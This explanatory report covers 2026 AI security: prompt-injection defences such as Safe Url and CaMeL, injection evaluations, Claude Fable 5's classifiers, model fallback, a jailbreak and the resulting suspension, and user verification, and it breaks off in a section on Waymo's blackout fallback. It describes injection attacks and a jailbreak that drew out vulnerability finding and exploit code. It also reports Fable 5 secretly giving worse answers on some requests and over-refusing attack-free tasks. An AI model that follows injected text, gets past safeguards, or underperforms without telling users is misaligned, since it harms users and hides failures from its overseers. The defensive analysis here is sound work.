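A developer can restrict an ability in the contexts where it is dangerous instead of removing it altogether. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes how the company finds those contexts with source-and-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the agent reads. A sink is an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so the developer can let the agent read web pages and follow most links, and put a control on only the links that could carry private information.

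Links need such a control because a web address can contain data as well as a destination. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT offers a link to a car search service, and the address includes the user's home city, London. The user probably wants this. But an attacker could also use a web page to try to mislead the agent into opening an address that contains private data. The owner of the receiving site could then read that data in the site's records.

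*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, OpenAI's safeguard against an agent leaking a user's data through the web addresses it loads. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, collected by a program with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent loads an address automatically, Safe Url checks whether that exact address is in the index. If so, the address existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data, so the agent can load it. If not, the system tells the agent to try another way, or warns the user and asks for confirmation.

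The company considered allowing only well-known sites, but many of these can forward a visitor to another site. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. Checking the whole address partly avoids both problems.

Safe Url can stop a leak without recognising the attack. Even if a page has completely deceived the agent, the address containing the user's data will probably not be in the index. This makes Safe Url more dependable than a filter, but only against leaks through web addresses. A page it allows may still contain false information or further hostile instructions. It also interrupts harmless links, because some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their pages and ChatGPT then requests confirmation for every link to them. Neither post gives the number of leaks stopped or harmless links interrupted.

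### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a more thorough separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models and keeps the one that decides what to do away from all outside text. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison describes the process roughly as follows:

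1. A planner model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address. The planner never receives the email or the address.
3. The interpreter tags the address with its origin. Anyone could have written the email, so the address counts as untrusted, and so does anything the program derives from it.
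4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the address is on a list that the user trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023. In his version, a hostile email could not make the system take an extra action, but it could make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL adds the tags and policies to deal with this.

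*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting guarantee. The agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, for example "if the meeting is on Monday, book a room". Untrusted text can affect which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add actions to the plan. The policies separately control which data can go where.

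CaMeL provides something like the separation that parameterised queries give a database. The quarantined model is still as easy to confuse as any other, which is consistent with David C's argument, but it has no tools to misuse. He cites Debenedetti and colleagues' work as an early example of design-based protection.

### What CaMeL does not cover

A hostile document can still make the quarantined model return a false summary, and it can mislead the agent into taking a branch that the attacker prefers. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found this to be a particular problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can check the recipient when an agent uses an email tool, but it is hard to write a policy for mouse clicks because a click at some point on the screen could mean almost anything.

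The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of how one piece of data depends on another. They built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that its information tracking is correct. The guarantee does not automatically extend to several agents working together. When one CaMeL agent passes text to another as an instruction, the second agent treats the text as trusted, even if it originally came from a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, the attack success rate fell from 0.2% to zero.

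An agent is harder to protect when the user wants it to act on what a document says. Garby and colleagues tested their own agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. Blocking untrusted files from influencing payments would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying genuine bills described in files. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks that CaMeL is meant to prevent. As with a supplier's new account number, someone outside the system has to confirm that the bill is genuine.

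### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests found larger drops in performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with several agents working together. Even with no data policies switched on, using CaMeL for each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent that finds an empty folder can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner allowed for that in advance.

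Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of the 48 runs that contained no attack, about half as many as with the policies off. With the policies off, a few attacks got through. Separating the planner from the data was enough to stop most of the others, because about two-thirds of the attacks in this test required actions that the user's task would never include. A company could therefore get much of the protection without the strictest policies, provided it can tolerate the attacks that remain.

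Foerster and colleagues' design for agents that operate a computer through its screen kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The better results for stronger models suggest that some of the performance loss will disappear as planners improve, but even a better planner cannot foresee everything a document might contain. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

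### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs compared two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the success rates, and the counts below are the whole numbers that fit those rates.

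| Models | Mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automated review of actions | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No review | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated review of actions | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access, no review | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents its result as evidence for auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action before Claude Code carries it out. The figures are stronger evidence that the models resist attacks than that the review helps. Only two attacks succeeded, both without review, and that split would occur by chance about one time in four if review made no difference. OpenAI's figures are better evidence that reviewing actions helps, since successful attacks against the same model fell by about 70%.

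Anthropic commissioned and paid for the evaluation, and it published the results while announcing its own product. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. This could have biased the results against Anthropic, because attacks tuned to one Claude model might work unusually well on its successors, or in its favour, because Anthropic may have trained the newer models to correct Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Nobody had tuned the attacks to the models being tested, which a determined attacker could do.

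Trajectory Labs also connected both products to the browser through its own software, so it did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. The results apply more to the models and their review modes than to the complete products. OpenAI released a new version of its automated review after the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that testing this version could give a different result.

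### How much zero successes can prove

If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no attempts succeed, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because they use the same hostile text and the same model, and a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4%. An assistant that faced 1,000 similar attacks in a year might then let through up to about 40, rather than up to four. The right bound for each model lies between these two, depending on how much the ten runs vary. Testing three models on the same scenarios does not add new scenarios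 either.

Garby and colleagues take the same precaution with their own results. In one set of tests, their agent resisted all 141 attacks, which consisted of three runs each of 47 combinations of task and attack. They based their estimate on the 47 combinations rather than the 141 runs, and concluded only that the true rate of resistance was probably at least 92.4%.

Repeated runs also weaken the comparison between the two companies. The 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol with review could have come from as few as five scenarios. If they did, and the two products were equally resistant, all five would involve the same product by chance about once in 16 comparisons. The 137 successes without review must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for that gap.

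A newer test ranks the companies differently. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for 949 attacked tasks in which several agents worked together. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an earlier model than the one Trajectory Labs tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks they used and does not prove that the model resists stronger ones. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

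## How Claude Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model

Defences against prompt injection are designed to protect the user. CaMeL, for example, builds its plan from the user's instructions, so it doesn't help if the user is planning a cyberattack. A developer whose model has dangerous abilities therefore also needs to screen users' requests and decide what happens to the ones it blocks.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They are two forms of one model and share the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners who defend important software, and released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model to copy this one's abilities). When a classifier blocks a request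 to Fable 5, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers instead.

This fallback reduces risk only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to write programs that exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, which handled the requests Fable 5 passed on at launch, did so in 8.8%. An attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 therefore loses access to most of the new model's dangerous ability, while someone with an innocent question still gets a good answer.

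### From written rules to a blocked request

Anthropic begins by writing rules, which it calls a constitution, for what a classifier should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons in which the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. A language model then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. The team translates and rephrases them, and disguises some with known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The classifier learns from these examples, so staff can change what it blocks by editing the rules and retraining it.

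For cybersecurity, Anthropic also collected examples of forbidden exchanges and used automated attackers to generate more. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. When someone uses Fable 5, the classifiers work roughly as follows:

1. A probe screens every exchange. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, so it costs almost nothing extra to run.
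2. If the probe's score is suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.
3. The checks continue while Fable 5 writes its answer, so the system can stop an answer partway through.
4. After a block, the newest suitable Opus model takes over in Anthropic's own apps, and a notice tells the user which model answered. Software that uses the API, the interface for developers, receives a refusal unless the developer has switched on the fallback.

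According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), follow-up questions stay with Opus after a request is blocked, because the blocked text is still in the conversation and would trigger the classifier again. If several agents are working together, only the one that made the blocked request changes model.

Text that the user did not type can also cause a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says the checks also cover files, search results and the assistant's memory. A lawyer who uploads a patent on a toxin might be switched to a weaker model without asking anything about toxins.

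### What the two classifier papers measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, with rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most requests in a subject. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

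That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. The team then trained a more practical version and tested it on automated attacks about chemical weapons. The protected model refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing needs rose by 23.7%. The practical version was not tested in the 3,000 hours of human attacks, so the paper's best evidence of strength comes from a different system than its low refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

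*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by having the classifier read each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. The paper also introduced the arrangement in which a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

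| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by human testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs about one fortieth of the computing power of the version that ran the larger classifier on everything. If the older system still added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

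The evidence for greater strength is thinner. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older system in their table refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% counts all refusals, including correct ones.

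Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two jailbreaks that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic's researchers wrote both papers, which cover only weapons. Fable 5's classifiers block far more subjects, so a refusal rate of 0.05% is weak evidence of how often they block requests. At launch, Anthropic said the fallback would occur in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A session can contain many requests, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

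### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is partly meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks. If the classifier blocks routine questions about finding software bugs, an attacker who gets one past it gains little. To get help with an actual attack, the attacker would have to get a much more obviously harmful request past the classifier.

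An invented example shows the price. Suppose Fable 5 receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and Anthropic can choose between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 (95%) | 99 (99%) |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 (0.5%) | about 50,000 (5%) |
| Flagged requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Setting B catches four more harmful requests and diverts about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 11,250 for each extra catch. B is worth using if missing a harmful request does more than 11,250 times as much damage as diverting a harmless one. If getting an answer from Opus instead of Fable 5 costs the average user 50 cents in time and quality, B is worth using once a missed request does about $5,600 of damage on average. If every flagged user instead got a flat refusal that cost them $10, the damage would have to exceed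 about $110,000, so the fallback makes a wide safety margin much easier to justify.

The four extra catches also understate B's advantage against a persistent attacker. With ten independent attempts, at least one gets through about 40% of the time under A and 10% under B. The main uncertainty is the damage figure. Most harmful requests probably cause no damage, but one might help cause a catastrophe, so the average damage depends on events that nobody can estimate well.

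Anthropic had its own staff and outside testers try to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and concluded that breaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible. It also ran ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which models exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, the rounds in which the model acts and sees the result, so an attacker might have kept some early progress. The runs were also undisguised benchmark tasks, and a skilled attacker would try to disguise the work.

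### The suspension in June 2026

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

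Anthropic disagreed with the order, calling it a misunderstanding and warning that the same standard would essentially halt all new model releases (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). It then ran the Amazon researchers' exploit task on eight less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All eight could produce the same demonstration.

Those tests support Anthropic's view that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, although the company ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

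On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This percentage doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the classifier gives programmers more false alarms and adds very little security, because weaker models freely do what it blocks.

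A wide safety margin made this kind of dispute more likely. Because Anthropic blocked routine security work as a precaution, there were many more ways to get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic could call such a breach minor, but the government had no agreed scale for checking that claim.

### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

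With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a common scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

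The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. It could still score high on ease if it worked on the first try. The June proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, and the developers who assign them have an interest in keeping them low. A common scale would at least let a government and a company argue about the same four criteria, but they would still have to agree on the score at which a model should be withdrawn.

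Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks to them quickly. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It asks for binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

### Narrowing the biology block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It had judged that the underlying model did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but this was much less clear than for earlier models. The company also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on such a weapon.

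On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help them study biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

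The 85% figure implies that Fable 5 now answers about 85 of every 100 biology requests it used to hand over. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and those related to professional research. It gives no percentage for this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reduction in false positives came with more false negatives.

A similar question applies to cybersecurity. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, says users of its programming tool will see around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Looser rules reduce complaints, as a more accurate classifier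 does, but they also let more requests through, so a fall in interventions does not by itself show that a safeguard has improved.

### Complaints about excessive blocking

Many users found the original safeguards excessive. One user, commenting below a company statement in June, complained that Fable 5 was "skittish" and kept leaving conversations. Another wanted it to stop blocking a security review that the model itself had suggested. A third objected that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have chosen Opus, and that switching back after every fallback was a nuisance.

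Anthropic replied that it had expected this frustration. It could have refined the biology classifier before releasing Fable 5, but that would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology. It chose to start with a broad block because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary block, and the August update suggests that Anthropic meant it to be temporary. The defence is less satisfying for professional biologists, whose work the system still sends to a weaker model.

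Users now also pay for some false positives. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June that Anthropic would not charge for the text of a request that a classifier blocked before any answer began. By September, Anthropic was charging for such requests on Opus 5 and 5.5 when they involved biology, distillation or advanced AI development. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

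### Restrictions that users could not see

At first, Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI differently. It worries that Claude could help other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, although it is unsure how severe this risk is. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to such requests at launch. Anthropic described the restriction in its system card but did not tell users when it affected an answer.

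After complaints, Anthropic announced on 11 June that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about biology and cybersecurity already did. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, posted by frb1 on Hacker News, reproduces the announcement and some of the replies. Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until it gets through. Because a hidden safeguard doesn't show them when a request is blocked, Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

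The argument for secrecy makes sense for attackers but leaves out the effects on everyone else. An engineer who sees that Opus answered can check the work, rephrase the request or appeal. If Fable 5 instead gives a deliberately worse answer without saying so, the engineer may put it into a product or spend days looking for a mistake of their own. Human oversight depends on people knowing when a system has stopped working normally, and Anthropic had withheld that information.

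Users now see a notice and a label on each answer from the weaker model. On Opus 5 and 5.5, they can also turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses after a block, and they choose what to do.

### What a benchmark score measures after a fallback

Visible labels did not solve a problem for people who test models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and its score assumes that one model did all of them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, describes how outside testers dealt with Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and counted the Opus answers as part of Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another firm, published two sets of results:

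| Test | Opus answers blocked requests | Blocked requests count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The higher science score reflects the performance someone gets from the combined service. The lower one is closer to what a software company gets through the API if it forgets to set up a fallback. Neither score measures the underlying model's scientific knowledge.

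Counting only the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself does not fix this, because the classifiers do not remove tasks at random. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. It passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the diverted tasks included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. If the diverted tasks were mostly scientific, the score on the rest is a poor measure of Fable 5's strength in science.

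Anthropic's own results show the same effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, though they are the same model with different safeguards.

The AI Security Institute has adapted its testing software to record which model produced each answer. The software's documentation, UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, warns that a refused task usually scores zero, the same as a failed one. A safety tester could badly misread a zero on a hacking test, which might mean that the model cannot hack or that a classifier stopped it from trying. An attacker who gets past the classifier will find out whether the model can hack. Anthropic therefore measured dangerous cyber abilities on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

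The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic required users of the model to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

### What better classifiers cannot settle

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find more in Fable 5. By the end of June, Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But experts outside its reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier system in the table that used a small classifier followed by a larger one. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could do the same.

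An attacker who stole the model's weights could also run it without the classifiers, which run alongside the model on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic thinks that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example through such a theft. It does not believe that such attackers are currently making this a priority. Filtering the training data would still protect a stolen model to some extent, but Anthropic wants biologists to be able to use the knowledge that filtering would remove.

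Even a classifier that nobody could trick would have trouble with dual-use requests, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone planning to use a pathogen or a toxin as a weapon could ask for help with the same laboratory steps.

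As with the email about a supplier's new bank account, the text of a request doesn't show who really sent it. If a scientist and an attacker send the same request, the classifier has to block both or allow both, and attackers have good reason to copy the way scientists write.

Handing the request to a weaker model is a compromise between these options. The scientist gets some help, and the attacker gets less than Fable 5 could give. The compromise has to change as the weaker models improve. Opus 5 needed no new biology classifier, because Anthropic considered it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 was more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and dual-use biology requests sent to it now fall back to Opus 5.

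### Checking who is asking

The alternative to passing a request to a weaker model is to check who sent it. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models with looser biology safeguards for internal research. The company developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. A separate Cyber Verification Program serves people who defend computer systems.

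OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity and their connection to an organisation, show that their research fits that organisation's purpose, and supply further documents on request. According to its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI limits access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers signs of good governance such as biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits there that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

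Verification lowers the chance that a request comes from a malicious user. Suppose 10,000 people want detailed help with a virus and one of them is malicious. If a vetting process approves 90% of the honest applicants and has a 1% chance of approving the malicious one, the chance that a user is malicious falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900,000 among those approved. The same request may then be reasonable to answer, even if it was too risky before. But the process also rejects about 1,000 honest researchers, and if it approves the malicious applicant, that person will get more help than an anonymous user would.

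These figures are invented, and a real vetting process would probably be much better at stopping a lone amateur than a government. A state weapons programme can supply a real laboratory, real biologists and convincing paperwork. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An approved organisation can also employ someone malicious or have its password stolen.

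Verification depends on information from outside the model. A university can confirm that someone works there, a biosafety committee knows what the laboratory does, and a government can check a name against records that a company cannot see. Software can process applications, but these institutions have to vouch for the applicants, and somebody has to answer for mistakes and hear appeals. Anthropic lacked such information in the June suspension and could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut out everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the order, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

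Such checks reduce privacy. Applicants have to hand over documents about themselves and their research, some of which may be commercially valuable. Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of misuse, which is easier if it keeps users' conversations. Its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store the data on cloud systems that the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff would do any human review. This would protect a company's secrets from Anthropic, but the company would have to investigate its own employees.

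Less formal checks could treat people with the same question differently. Anthropic says it is working to factor "account trust signals" into what its classifiers block. An established customer might then see fewer false positives without filling in any forms, while a newcomer might get the weaker model and have no way of knowing why.

Any scheme that relies on institutions will also favour people who belong to them. A scientist between jobs, a student or a small company may have a good reason to ask but no recognised organisation to confirm it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, tries to limit this problem in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It recommends matching the strictness of access controls to each tool's risk, so that low-risk tools stay easy to obtain, and asks the platforms that host these tools to keep access equitable.

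Access can depend on nationality as well as profession. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was coordinating with the US government on adding others, including foreign partners. A virologist in Kenya would have to wait for the outcome even if she had good reasons to use the model.

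## Waymo's fallback in the San Francisco blackout

When Claude Fable 5 passes a risky request to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer. But a driverless taxi that cannot determine how to proceed has a passenger inside and traffic behind it. It must either continue or stop, and both can cause harm.

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a fallback that worked in small power cuts. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many Waymo cars needed that fallback at the same time.

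### What a driverless car does when it is unsure

When its software is unsure, a driverless car can continue cautiously, ask a person for help, or end the trip by stopping somewhere safe enough in the circumstances. Engineers call such a stop a minimal risk condition. A car with a failing sensor could usually achieve this by pulling into a parking space, but not by stopping in the middle of a junction.

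Asking a person for help is known as remote assistance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a Waymo car in difficulty automatically contacts a remote team. A team member advises the car on the safest action without taking control of it, and the car then usually proceeds by itself.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, classifies the car by what it does while it waits for advice. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would class it as level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that the system handles its own fallback. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate, meaning that the system still depends on a person to take over. For four years, Smith has pressed for the industry standard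 to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

Pulling over to stop can also be dangerous if the car misunderstands its situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from General Motors' driverless car company, Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is sensible after many minor collisions, but its software had not recognised that she was underneath, and it dragged her along the road. Regulators took away Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, whereas many of the Waymo cars that stayed in place two years later should have moved.

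### The afternoon of 20 December

Waymo designs its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Without this check, a car that wrongly judged a signal to be dead could drive through a red light. Waymo introduced the check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

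The most detailed accounts of the day are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. The city replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. The first of the times below comes from the electricity company, as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025).

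| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | A major outage begins after a fire at a substation. At its peak, it affects about 130,000 customers | Smart Cities Dive |
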